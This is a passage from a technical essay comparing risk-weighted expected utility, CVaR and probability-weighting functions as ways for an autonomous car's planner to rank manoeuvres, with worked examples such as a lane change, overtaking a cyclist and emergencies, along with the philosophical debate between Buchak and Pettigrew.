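The gap has a lower chance of injury and lower expected harm than the barrier. With r(p) = p², the loss weight is w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². For the gap, the 30% chance of any injury gets a weight of 0.51 and the 10% chance of a grave injury gets 0.19, so the total is 0.51 × 1 + 0.19 × 9 = 2.22. For the barrier, the weights are 0.99 and 0.078, and the total is 1.70. The barrier has the lower total, so the car takes it under REU. These probabilities are far higher than in ordinary driving, where squaring has much less effect on the ranking.

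*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows that the same sum can be done outcome by outcome, which makes the weights easier to see. For the gap, a grave injury has a weight of 0.19 and a light injury has a weight of 0.51 − 0.19 = 0.32, which is 1.6 times its probability. For the barrier, a light injury's weight is only 1.06 times its probability, because the outcome is better in only one case in ten and worse in only one in twenty-five. Relative to its probability, a light injury therefore counts for more in the gap than at the barrier, although its severity is 1 in both.

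This complicates the software. Expected harms add up, so a planner like Geisslinger's can calculate the risk to each road user separately and then combine the results. To calculate REU, the planner needs the probability of each possible total severity over the whole trajectory, including the chance that two collisions happen together. Briggs, who reviewed Buchak's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, considers a general form of this difficulty a drawback of the theory, since it is hard to break a decision into parts that keep the same value in every context.

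### Why the weights must follow the ranking

Applying w to the probability of each accident separately and multiplying by the full severity would be simpler, but it can rank an option above one that stochastically dominates it, which no sensible rule should do. Wakker's *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* describes this approach as natural at first sight but questionable. An option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of harm, its chance of harm at least that bad is no higher, and for some level it is lower.

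Suppose a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of an accident with a severity of 10. With the same w as before, separate weighting gives it 0.19 × 10 = 1.90. Now suppose that braking slightly earlier would reduce the severity to 9.99 in half of those accidents. Separate weighting now counts two possible accidents, each with a probability of 5% and a weight of 0.0975, and the total rises to 1.95. The planner would reject the earlier braking even though it makes some accidents milder and none worse. The rank-dependent formula gives w(0.10) × 9.99 + w(0.05) × 0.01, or about 1.899, which is slightly below 1.90, as it should be. A planner that distinguishes crashes by speed and angle routinely divides accidents in this way, so it could not use separate weighting safely.

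### The worst of several draws

With r(p) = p², the REU of a manoeuvre equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent runs. The worse result is at least as good as some level x only if both results are, and the probability of this is the square of the probability for a single run. Replacing each Pᵢ in the expected-utility sum with its square, as r(p) = p² does, therefore gives the expected utility of the worse result.

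On the icy hill, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two attempts at the gap ends in a grave injury, and a 32% chance that the worse result is a light injury. The expected severity of the worse attempt is 0.19 × 10 + 0.32 × 1 = 2.22, as before.

By the same reasoning, r(p) = p^k scores a manoeuvre by the expected worst of k draws:

$$w(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This is the chance that harm of a given level or above occurs at least once in k independent draws. When k = 3, the gap scores 3.10 and the barrier 2.04. When k = 1, the rule reduces to expected harm, and as k grows, the score approaches the worst possible severity. A planner that already simulates many possible futures could estimate the score by randomly grouping the simulations into sets of k and averaging the worst harm from each set. A designer can also use k to explain to an assessor how cautious the car is. The value of k need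 not be a whole number, and the formula does not assume that the car will face the situation k times.

### Average loss in the tail and worst-case choice

Engineers and financial analysts often use another measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. If α is that share, the loss weight is

$$w(p) = \min(p/\alpha,\,1)$$

With α = 20%, the worst fifth of cases for the gap consists of the 10% with a grave injury and another 10% with a light one, so the average severity is 5.5. For the barrier, it consists of the 4% of cases with a grave injury and another 16% with a light one, so the average is 2.8. The formula gives the same numbers because the step from no injury to a light one has its full weight of 1 in both manoeuvres, while the step from light to grave has a weight of 0.5 for the gap and 0.2 for the barrier.

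The maximin principle in Geisslinger's planner, which judges each manoeuvre by its worst possible outcome, sets w(p) = 1 for every probability above zero. Both manoeuvres on the hill then score 10, because each could end in a grave injury.

Strictly speaking, neither of these loss weights fits Buchak's theory. As Easwaran explains, her r must increase everywhere, so that improving any possible outcome makes the option better. With CVaR, r is flat over the best 1 − α of cases, so two manoeuvres with the same worst fifth would tie even if one caused light injuries far more often in the remaining cases. With worst-case choice, only the single worst outcome matters.

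To keep the priority of the worst case without ignoring everything else, Easwaran proposes a risk function that grows without limit as p approaches 1, for example R(p) = −log(1 − p). If two options have different worst outcomes, the option with the milder one ranks higher. If their worst outcomes are equal, the ranking depends on the other outcomes, which get finite weights. On the icy hill, where improvements over a grave injury are worth 9 (light injury) or 10 (no injury), the barrier scores 29.1 and the gap 21.9, so the barrier ranks higher. This breaks ties, but a difference in worst outcomes still overrides every other difference, however unlikely those worst outcomes are.

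### Where the formula came from

Most of the mathematics predates Buchak's work and was developed for other purposes. The economist John Quiggin introduced the rank-dependent formula in 1982 as "anticipated utility". Wikipedia's *Rank-dependent expected utility* (2006) describes it as an attempt to account for behaviour that expected utility could not easily explain, such as the same people buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Other researchers questioned parts of the mathematics, and Quiggin and Wakker's *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) answered them with a small change to the axioms.

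Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 takes payoffs at face value and transforms only the probabilities. Expected utility does the reverse. In Yaari's theory, a person can therefore dislike risk while valuing every extra pound as much as the last. The formula, as the Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives it, is an integral. In terms of harm, it becomes

$$H_w = \int_0^{\infty} w\bigl(P(\text{severity} > t)\bigr)\,dt$$

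This is the sum from the icy hill example, rewritten for a continuous injury scale. In the lane-change case, Thoma counts two deaths as exactly twice as bad as one. A planner that did the same, and whose caution came only from w, would apply Yaari's theory to lives instead of money.

Cumulative prospect theory describes how people choose in practice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) treat gains and losses separately, and they found a fourfold pattern in their experiments. People avoid risk when gains are likely and when losses are unlikely, but seek it when gains are unlikely and when losses are likely. Accidents in ordinary traffic are unlikely losses, so the pattern predicts caution. When the car can hardly avoid a crash, it predicts that people would rather gamble on escaping harm altogether.

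Buchak's formula is the same as Quiggin's, except that it uses the chooser's own degrees of belief as probabilities. It treats gains and losses alike. The important difference is in purpose. Quiggin's theory, like Tversky and Kahneman's, could succeed by predicting that people give extra weight to bad outcomes, even if they are mistaken to do so. Buchak argues that giving bad outcomes extra weight need not be a mistake, and a designer who deliberately builds such a weighting into a car needs an argument of that kind.

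### The Allais choices

Buchak's main example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) consists of two separate choices between lotteries. The choices are easiest to follow with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

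| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 makes them millionaires for certain.

No utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set to zero, preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M). Preferring L4 to L3 means that u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M), and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M). These inequalities contradict each other, however quickly the marginal utility of money declines.

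REU can produce both preferences. With r(p) = p², it does so if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million. For someone who values every dollar equally, the ratio is 5, and r(p) = p² favours L3 over L4. With r(p) = p³, which values a gamble by the expected utility of the worst of three independent draws, even that person would make both Allais choices.

The choices conflict with the sure-thing principle, under which two options that have the same result in some event should be compared only on the remaining events. L1 and L2 have the same result for tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4. For tickets 1–11, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. A person who follows the principle must therefore prefer L1 and L3, or L2 and L4. Under REU, the results for tickets 12–100 matter because they change how the other results rank.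 Ticket 1 is the only ticket that wins nothing in L3, but one of ninety in L1.

### The axioms and what they make it possible to measure

Buchak's representation theorem starts from preferences instead of formulas. If a person's preferences satisfy seven axioms, then exactly one probability function and one risk function fit them, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Temperature scales have the same freedom, as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit shows. Easwaran goes through the axioms one by one. In simplified form, they are:

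| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The person can compare any two options, and the preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C). |
| Statewise dominance | An option at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall, and better if it does better in states that can matter. |
| Preference richness | Some outcomes are better than others, and there are enough of them in between to make two options exactly equal. |
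| Small event continuity | A change that affects only a sufficiently unlikely event does not reverse a strict preference. |
| Comonotonic Archimedean axiom | Repeated equal steps in value eventually pass any limit, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad. |
| Comonotonic trade-off consistency | The difference in value between two outcomes is the same whichever trade-off the person uses to measure it. |
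| Strong comparative probability | Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prizes. |

The important change from expected utility is that Buchak requires consistent trade-offs only among comonotonic options, rather than across all options. Two options are comonotonic if no state is better than another under one option but worse under the other. In the Allais lotteries, ticket 1 is better than ticket 12 in L2 but worse in L3, so L2 and L3 are not comonotonic. The weaker requirement does not cover that combination, so REU allows the Allais choices.

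The theorem matters for designing surveys and planners because it shows that a large enough set of choices can separate the severity scale from the attitude to risk, which a single decision to stay in lane cannot do. To find the utilities, an experimenter would first hold the ranking of the states fixed and find out which improvements people regard as equally large. To find r, the experimenter would then vary the probability of the best event and measure how much weight people give that event.

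In *Risk and Rationality*, a review that shares its title with Buchak's book, Ahmed objects to giving up the sure-thing principle. Someone with r(p) = p² for whom $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million prefers L4 to L3. If told that the winning ticket was among the first eleven, this person would prefer L3, because a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million then has an REU of 1.65, against 1 for a certain $1 million. If told that it was among the others, they would be indifferent between the two lotteries. Ahmed considers it irrational to choose L4 without the news when neither piece of news would give them a reason to choose it.

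Buchak replies that dominance should apply to single states, and there is a state, ticket 1, in which L3 is worse. News that groups this ticket with ten winning ones hides the possibility that worried the person. Her reply explains why L4 can be reasonable before the draw, but it does not remove the reversal, which causes further difficulties when someone has to choose in stages as information arrives.

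### Caution as a judgement about means

Buchak's positive argument concerns instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends. Utilities measure how much a person values each end, and probabilities measure how likely each option is to bring it about. A single option could lead to any of several ends, so the person must also decide how much a chance of doing better makes up for a chance of doing worse. Expected utility theory settles this by weighting every improvement by its probability. Buchak holds that this is one of several reasonable policies, and that adopting it also means taking an attitude to risk.

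The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility can account for both preferences only by giving the second cup a lower value than the first, which is wrong for the second drinker. REU can value the two cups equally for that drinker and represent the reluctance to take the risk with the risk function r.

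An example in Ahmed's review shows how strong such an attitude can be. A person with r(p) = p² who values every cent equally is offered a bet that wins or loses $1 on a fair coin flip. The loss has a weight of three quarters and the win a weight of one quarter, so the person would pay up to 50 cents to avoid the bet. The bet would become acceptable if the loss were 67 cents smaller or the win $2 larger.

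If Buchak is right, a designer can give extra weight to grave accidents without making an error of reasoning. Her argument does not show that the designer should do so, because r(p) = p and a very steep r are also rational in her theory. The argument also applies to people choosing for themselves, and Buchak has proposed a separate principle for choosing on behalf of others.

### Pettigrew's redescription

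The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts the preferences that REU allows but denies that they require a new theory. Defenders of expected utility have long replied to Allais that the table describes the outcomes incompletely. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L3 gets nothing and also regrets having passed up a guaranteed million. If the outcome is "$0 and regret", it can have a lower utility than plain $0 in L1, and the contradiction disappears.

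Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) turns this reply into a general method. It pairs each outcome with the choice that led to it, as in "a light injury, from steering for the gap". The pair's utility is the plain outcome's utility multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's REU weight to its probability. On the icy hill, the gap has a severity of 1.6 for a light injury and 19 for a grave one, while the barrier has 1.06 and 19.6. With these severities, ordinary expected harm is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.22 for the gap and 1.70 for the barrier, which are exactly the REU scores.

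Buchak had already raised two objections to this kind of move. The first is that if every outcome belongs to only one option, we can assign it any utility, so expected utility can fit any preferences. Pettigrew avoids this by using a fixed formula to tie each pair to the value of getting the same outcome for certain. The second is that means-end reasoning should assign utility to ends, and a pair mixes the end with the means. Pettigrew answers with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a person who can reasonably regard a death at their own hands as worse than the same death at someone else's. He argues that since we already let the act affect how bad an outcome is, we can let risk affect it too.

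Replying in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes that Pettigrew's method is consistent and avoids the problem of unlimited freedom, but she objects that the new utilities have no clear meaning. In one example, the method turns a gamble's utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 into 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks last. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities changes no preference, just as moving the zero of a thermometer changes no temperature. But the new utilities become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome ranks above the worst. If the numbers measured how much someone wanted each pair of outcome and gamble, their order should not depend on where the scale starts.

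Pettigrew also argues for expected utility on the grounds that the value a person gives an option should be a good estimate of how well it will turn out, and that estimates other than expectations are needlessly inaccurate. Buchak works through a case with a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each worth 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so the squared errors total 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second.

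Buchak accepts the arithmetic but replies that squared error treats mistakes about winning and losing bets alike, whereas a risk-averse person cares more about getting the bad cases right. More fundamentally, she denies that the value of a means is an estimate of its result. She concedes that someone who accepts REU cannot regard these values as attempts at accuracy in the ordinary sense. In the icy hill example, 2.22 is not a forecast of the harm from steering for the gap.

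The car would behave the same way under either description, so watching it drive cannot settle the dispute, but the choice of description affects what a designer has to defend. Buchak's formula gives a light injury one severity, which an assessor can compare with medical evidence, and represents caution in a separate function. Pettigrew's method changes the severity of the same injury depending on the manoeuvre that caused it, although the injury is no worse for the person who suffers it. Keeping severity and caution separate makes the planner easier to check, even for someone who thinks Pettigrew has the better account of rationality.

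## When risk weighting changes the chosen manoeuvre

Squaring the probabilities changed the car's choice on the icy hill, where injuries were likely. In ordinary traffic, the chance of an accident is usually well below 1%. When both possible accidents are that rare, the car nearly always chooses the same manoeuvre under risk-weighted expected utility (REU) as under expected harm, unless the risk function is extremely steep close to certainty.

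### Why the weighting cancels out between rare accidents

The argument for this is an original calculation and does not come from Buchak or Thoma. It needs only the assumption that r is smooth near certainty, so that a straight line approximates it there. With r′(1) for the slope of r at 1, the loss weight becomes

$$w(p) = 1 - r(1-p) \approx r'(1)\,p$$

For r(p) = p² the slope is 2, so a small probability counts for about twice its size. For r(p) = p^k the slope is k. Putting this into the formula for risk-weighted harm gives

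$$H_w \approx r'(1)\,\bigl[P_{\text{any}}\,s_1 + P_{\text{worse}}\,(s_2-s_1)\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is expected harm, so REU multiplies the expected harm of every manoeuvre by the same constant, and the ranking does not change.

In Thoma's lane change, staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. With r(p) = p², staying scores w(0.003) × 1 = 0.005991 and changing lanes scores w(0.001) × 2 = 0.003998. Both scores are almost exactly double the expected deaths, 0.003 and 0.002, so changing lanes is the better choice under REU as well as under expected harm.

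This is surprising for a theory of risk aversion, but it happens because a convex r mainly discounts benefits that occur in few possible futures. Here the benefit is that nobody dies, which happens in 99.7% of futures if the car stays in its lane and 99.9% if it changes lanes. A smooth r gives those two proportions nearly the same weight.

The straight line is an approximation, so the two rules can still disagree in near ties. For r(p) = p^k, a closer approximation is

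$$w(p) \approx kp\left[1-\frac{(k-1)\,p}{2}\right]$$

The two rules can then differ only if the expected harms are within a fraction of about (k − 1)p/2 of each other, where p is the largest accident probability involved. With k = 2 and p = 0.3%, that fraction is 0.15%. The car would stay in its lane under expected harm if the crash killed more than three people, and under REU the threshold would be 2.997.

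In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, the expected harms of the close and wide passes differed by 2.3%. No collision probability exceeded 0.6%, so squaring could reverse a gap of at most about 0.3%, and REU also chooses the close pass. A planner that scores hundreds of similar trajectories will encounter smaller gaps, and REU will sometimes choose a slightly different trajectory from the one that minimises expected harm, though their expected harms will be almost identical.

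### How much risk aversion it takes to stay in lane

A larger k eventually reverses the lane-change decision, but only when k reaches about 480. A 0.1% risk then has a weight of about 0.38 and a 0.3% risk about 0.76, so a 0.1% risk of two deaths scores the same as a 0.3% risk of one. A designer who chose this k would be judging each manoeuvre by the worst of 480 independent attempts.

A car with k = 480 would behave unacceptably in other situations, because a 1% chance of a death would have a weight of 0.99. The planner would treat that chance as almost the same as a certain death, and would hardly distinguish a manoeuvre with a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian from one with a 50% chance.

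Thoma pairs the lane change with a second case, in which a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, just as she expects many to stay in lane, and offers both as examples of pure risk aversion. Under REU with r(p) = p², the uncertain rescue is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than one, so the team goes to the certain rescue. Any k above about 1.6 gives that result. Moderate risk aversion can therefore explain the rescue choice, but the same r will not explain why a person stays in lane.

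Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the tail, has a similar threshold. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning for planetary exploration, gives a formula that makes it easy to find:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_s \left\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z-s)^+\bigr] \right\}$$

Z is the loss, α is the share of cases in the tail, and (Z − s)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds s, or zero if it doesn't exceed s. The best s is the loss at the edge of the tail. If an accident is less likely than α, the tail also contains cases without an accident, so the loss at its edge is zero and the formula reduces to expected harm divided by α. With a 10% tail, staying in lane scores 0.03 and changing lanes scores 0.02.

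If the car stays in its lane, a tail smaller than 0.3% consists entirely of fatal accidents, so the score for staying remains at 1 as the tail shrinks further. The score for changing lanes continues to rise and passes 1 when the tail is smaller than 0.2%, so CVaR keeps the car in its lane only below that threshold.

### Weights that rise steeply from zero

These results depend on r being smooth at certainty. A designer can avoid them with a loss weight such as w(p) = p^δ, where δ is less than 1. The corresponding risk function, r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^δ, is convex and increasing, so Buchak's theory permits it, but its slope at certainty is infinite.

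With this weight, staying in lane scores 0.003^δ and changing lanes scores 2 × 0.001^δ. The car stays if 3^δ is less than 2, which means δ is below about 0.63. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the result would be the same for risks of three in a million and one in a million. The weights that illustrated probability weighting at the start, where 0.1% counted as 0.4% and 0.3% as 0.7%, also meet this condition, because they rise roughly as p^0.51 between those two points.

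Experiments on how people weigh probabilities give estimates close to the threshold. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money, and fitted this function to their choices about losses:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\delta}{\bigl(p^\delta+(1-p)^\delta\bigr)^{1/\delta}}$$

For small probabilities this is close to p^δ, and it reverses the decision to change lanes when δ is below about 0.65. The median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69. With that value, staying scores 0.0177 and changing lanes 0.0168, so the typical subject's weights narrowly favour changing lanes. The same study found that subjects minded the second unit of a loss slightly less than the first. If that applied to lives, two deaths would count as 1.84 times as bad as one, which would favour changing lanes more clearly.

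Estimates of how sensitive people are to probability vary a great deal between studies. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. On its scale, 1 means that people weigh probabilities almost linearly, and lower values mean that they overweight small ones. The average was 0.68, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.83, a range that includes the threshold.

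The answer also depends on which mathematical function the researchers fitted. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived from axioms the function

$$w(p) = \exp\bigl(-(-\ln p)^a\bigr)$$

which is even steeper near zero. A third common choice, the log-odds function, applies a power to the odds p/(1 − p) instead of to the probability. Setting the sensitivity in all three functions to the average of 0.68 produces different decisions.

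| Function | Weight of 0.1% | Weight of 0.3% | Score for staying | Score for changing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.90% | 1.88% | 0.0188 | 0.0180 | Change lanes |
| Log-odds | 0.90% | 1.89% | 0.0189 | 0.0181 | Change lanes |
| Prelec | 2.42% | 3.66% | 0.0366 | 0.0484 | Stay in lane |

Prelec's function reverses the lane-change decision for any a below about 0.84, which includes more than three quarters of the published estimates if we read them as values of a. We cannot tell from the experiments which function is right for traffic. Imai and colleagues note that the log-odds function and a general version of Prelec's differ noticeably only at extreme probabilities, which experiments rarely include. Tversky and Kahneman call their own function a good approximation between 5% and 95%. The probabilities in the lane change are far outside that range, so applying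 any of these functions to it means extrapolating from gambles with less extreme probabilities.

Estimates of sensitivity also vary with how researchers ask the question. In the meta-analysis, sensitivity was 0.17 lower when people compared a gamble with a list of certain amounts than when they chose between two options, and 0.15 lower when the stakes were things like health or time instead of real money. Imai and colleagues warn against treating such differences as causal, but each is larger than the gap between the average estimate and the threshold. The estimates for health and time might suggest that people would be more inclined to stay in lane when lives are at stake, although few studies have used such outcomes.

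Even if Prelec's function described people accurately, a designer would have reason to hesitate before copying it. Prelec points out that as two probabilities shrink in a fixed ratio, the ratio of their weights approaches 1, so the size of the outcome alone eventually decides the choice. Suppose a car must choose between a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person and a one-in-ten-million chance of killing two. With a = 0.65, the value Prelec uses to illustrate small probabilities, the first risk is ten times as likely but has only 1.8 times the weight. The car would accept the first risk to avoid the second, although the first has five times the expected number of deaths.

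### Trading a small risk against a certain delay

REU can change the car's behaviour in ordinary traffic when one manoeuvre carries a small risk of harm and the other a certain loss. A certain loss always has weight 1, while a small risk has weight r′(1) times its probability. The constant r′(1) therefore no longer cancels when the two manoeuvres are compared, and it multiplies the weight of harm relative to the certain loss.

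Suppose a car is behind a cyclist who will turn off in 75 seconds. Overtaking now adds a one-in-50-million chance of killing the cyclist, and waiting adds no risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For simplicity, assume the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour.

The expected cost of overtaking is $14.2 million divided by 50 million, or 28 cents. Waiting costs 42 cents, so a car that minimises expected cost would overtake. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted cost of overtaking is 57 cents, so the car waits. The longest delay it would accept to avoid this risk rises from 51 seconds to 102.

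A designer who kept expected harm as the objective and valued a life at $28.4 million would get the same 102 seconds. Someone watching the car behind cyclists could not tell which method it used. A dollar value for harm is easier to explain to an assessor, and regulators already have to set one. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, and the department has official values for both safety and travel time.

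A designer who applies a risk function to the value of a statistical life may also count caution twice. Economists usually estimate this value from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If people overweight small risks when they make those decisions, the official figure already includes the extra weight, and the risk function adds more.

The delay example also shows a major drawback of weighting probabilities to make the car stay in lane. Each method that reverses the decision to change lanes multiplies the weight given to very small risks by several hundred.

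| Weighting | Lane change | Longest wait behind the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Change lanes | 51 seconds |
| r(p) = p² | Change lanes | 102 seconds |
| CVaR, 10% tail | Change lanes | 8.5 minutes |
| r(p) = p^480 | On the threshold | 6.8 hours |
| CVaR, 0.2% tail | On the threshold | 7.1 hours |
| w(p) = p^0.63 | On the threshold | 10 hours |

The designer could shorten the waits by lowering the dollar value placed on harm, but this would greatly undervalue likely accidents. With k = 480, dividing the $14.2 million by 480 would restore the 51-second limit and value avoiding a certain death at about $30,000. A severity scale that treats two deaths as more than three times as bad as one also keeps the car in its lane, without changing the wait behind a single cyclist.

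### Tail levels in published driving planners

Several recent planners use CVaR with tails much larger than 0.2%. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) gives 5% as an example of a risk tolerance and explains that this does not mean the car runs a 5% risk. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, tested tails of 10% and 30% on 300 recorded driving sessions, with 15 candidate four-second trajectories. These tails are 25 to 150 times too large to reverse the lane change. If the planners applied them to harm, they would rank any two rare accidents exactly as expected harm does.

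Chang and Ahmed apply CVaR to the clearance in metres between the car and the nearest road user. Clearance varies across all the predicted futures, including those without a collision, so its tail average is not a fixed multiple of its mean. CVaR can therefore change the choice of trajectory in ordinary traffic by favouring one whose clearance varies less. But a metre of clearance from a cyclist counts the same as a metre from a lorry, and the measure ignores the car's speed, so it makes the car cautious about coming close to others regardless of how severe a collision would be.

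Their results suggest that CVaR is useful mainly as protection against optimistic predictions. They calculated how much to subtract from each predicted clearance so that the true clearance would be at least the corrected value in 90% of sessions. This correction was 1.43 metres when the planner relied on a single prediction and 0.03 metres when it used CVaR. It was the same for the 10% and 30% tails, so making the planner more averse to bad cases added little once it was considering several futures.

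*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses a different loss, the amount by which the distance to another road user falls short of a required minimum, or zero if the car keeps enough distance. If shortfalls occur in a smaller share of the sampled futures than the tail covers, the tail average is again a fixed multiple of the average shortfall across all samples, so CVaR ranks the manoeuvres in the same order as the plain average.

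CVaR can also serve as a limit. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025), the tail level is the highest acceptable probability of a collision. Requiring the tail average to be safe guarantees that the collision probability stays below that level, and is stricter than limiting the probability directly. Such a limit rules out some manoeuvres, much like the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner, but does not rank the rest.

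Smaller tails would be hard to use because these planners estimate CVaR from a finite number of sampled futures. A 0.2% tail contains only one future in 500. If a planner sampled 100 futures, the fatal crash in Thoma's lane change would appear in fewer than one evaluation in ten, and the planner would usually score the manoeuvre as if the crash could not happen.

Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, object that CVaR and similar measures can make a car too conservative, because they put most of the weight on dangerous behaviour by others and little or none on normal behaviour. The delay example supports part of this complaint. A 10% tail multiplies the weight of a rare accident relative to a certain delay by ten, and a 5% tail multiplies it by twenty. A planner that applied CVaR to its total cost would therefore be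 much more cautious, but no more inclined to avoid the more serious of two rare accidents.

Zhao and Soatto's method minimises expected cost but changes the predictions. A neural network predicts how others will normally behave, then generates extra predictions in which someone moves towards the car's planned path. The planner averages the cost over a mixture of the two. Zhao and Soatto argue that ordinary prediction models underestimate rare behaviour such as jaywalking, and that the mixture corrects for this.

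Although the method is formally neutral towards risk, it could keep the car in its lane. Suppose that the planner minimises expected deaths, and that the extra predictions end in a collision half the time whichever manoeuvre the car is considering. If the extra predictions make up more than about 0.2% of the mixture, staying in lane has fewer expected deaths under the mixture. The original probabilities of 0.3% and 0.1% then matter less than the difference between one death and two. An assessor who checked only that the planner minimises an expectation would miss the caution, because it is in the probabilities. If the original estimates were accurate, the mixture would also make the car choose the manoeuvre with more expected deaths.

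### Emergencies, where accidents are likely

When an accident is likely, the straight-line approximation fails and even moderate risk aversion can change the manoeuvre. Suppose a car must either accept a harm of 1 for certain or take a 40% chance of a harm of 2. The chance has an expected harm of 0.8, so a car that minimises expected harm takes it. With r(p) = p², the 40% chance has a weight of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which makes the risk-weighted harm 1.28, so a car that minimises risk-weighted harm accepts the harm of 1.

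The two rules lead to different choices when the chance of the greater harm is between 29% and 50%. Below 29% both favour risking the greater harm, and above 50% both favour the certain harm. For r(p) = p^k, the weight w(p) is always between p and kp, so a car using REU never chooses a manoeuvre with more than k times the expected harm of an alternative. With k = 2 it can at most double the expected harm, and it comes close to doing so only when it accepts a near-certain harm to avoid a rare one.

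In the fourfold pattern of choices about money, people tend to do the opposite and gamble when losses are likely. Tversky and Kahneman calculated from their median estimates that a certain loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, although the expected loss from that gamble is $128. For all 25 subjects, a 50% chance of a loss had a weight below one half, whereas r(p) = p² gives it a weight of three quarters. A planner that copied these attitudes would gamble more often in an emergency than one that minimised expected harm, and a planner with a convex r would gamble less. A designer therefore cannot defend a convex r for emergencies by saying that it reproduces how people treat risk.

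The table below applies the rules to the lane change, the 75-second wait and the emergency. REU with r(p) = p² and expected harm with a doubled price of harm differ only in the emergency.

| Rule | Lane change | Cyclist ahead | Certain harm of 1 or 40% chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-probability minimisation | Change lanes | Wait | Take the chance |
| Expected harm | Change lanes | Overtake | Take the chance |
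| Expected harm, price of harm doubled | Change lanes | Wait | Take the chance |
| REU, r(p) = p² | Change lanes | Wait | Accept the certain harm |
| REU, r(p) = p^500 | Stay in lane | Wait | Accept the certain harm |
| CVaR, 10% tail | Change lanes | Wait | Accept the certain harm |
| CVaR, 0.1% tail | Stay in lane | Wait | Accept the certain harm |
| Loss weight p^0.6 | Stay in lane | Wait | Accept the certain harm |
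| Tversky and Kahneman's weights, δ = 0.69 | Change lanes | Wait | Take the chance |
| Prelec's weights, a = 0.68 | Stay in lane | Wait | Take the chance |
| Worst case only | Stay in lane | Wait | Accept the certain harm |

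## Making multi-death accidents count for more on the severity scale

In Thoma's example, a designer can also keep the car in its lane by minimising expected harm on a severity scale that rises faster than the number of deaths. Unlike the steep probability weights, such a scale does not inflate every small risk, but the designer has to explain why two deaths in one accident are worse than two deaths in separate accidents.

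### How steep the scale has to be

The simplest scale of this kind raises the number of deaths n to a power a, so that severity is n^a. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of one death and an expected severity of 0.003, whatever the value of a. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of two deaths and an expected severity of 0.001 × 2^a. The car therefore stays in its lane if

$$0.001\times 2^a > 0.003 \iff 2^a > 3 \iff a > \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2} \approx 1.58$$

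An alternative is to let severity grow exponentially:

$$s(n) = \frac{e^{\lambda n}-1}{\lambda}$$

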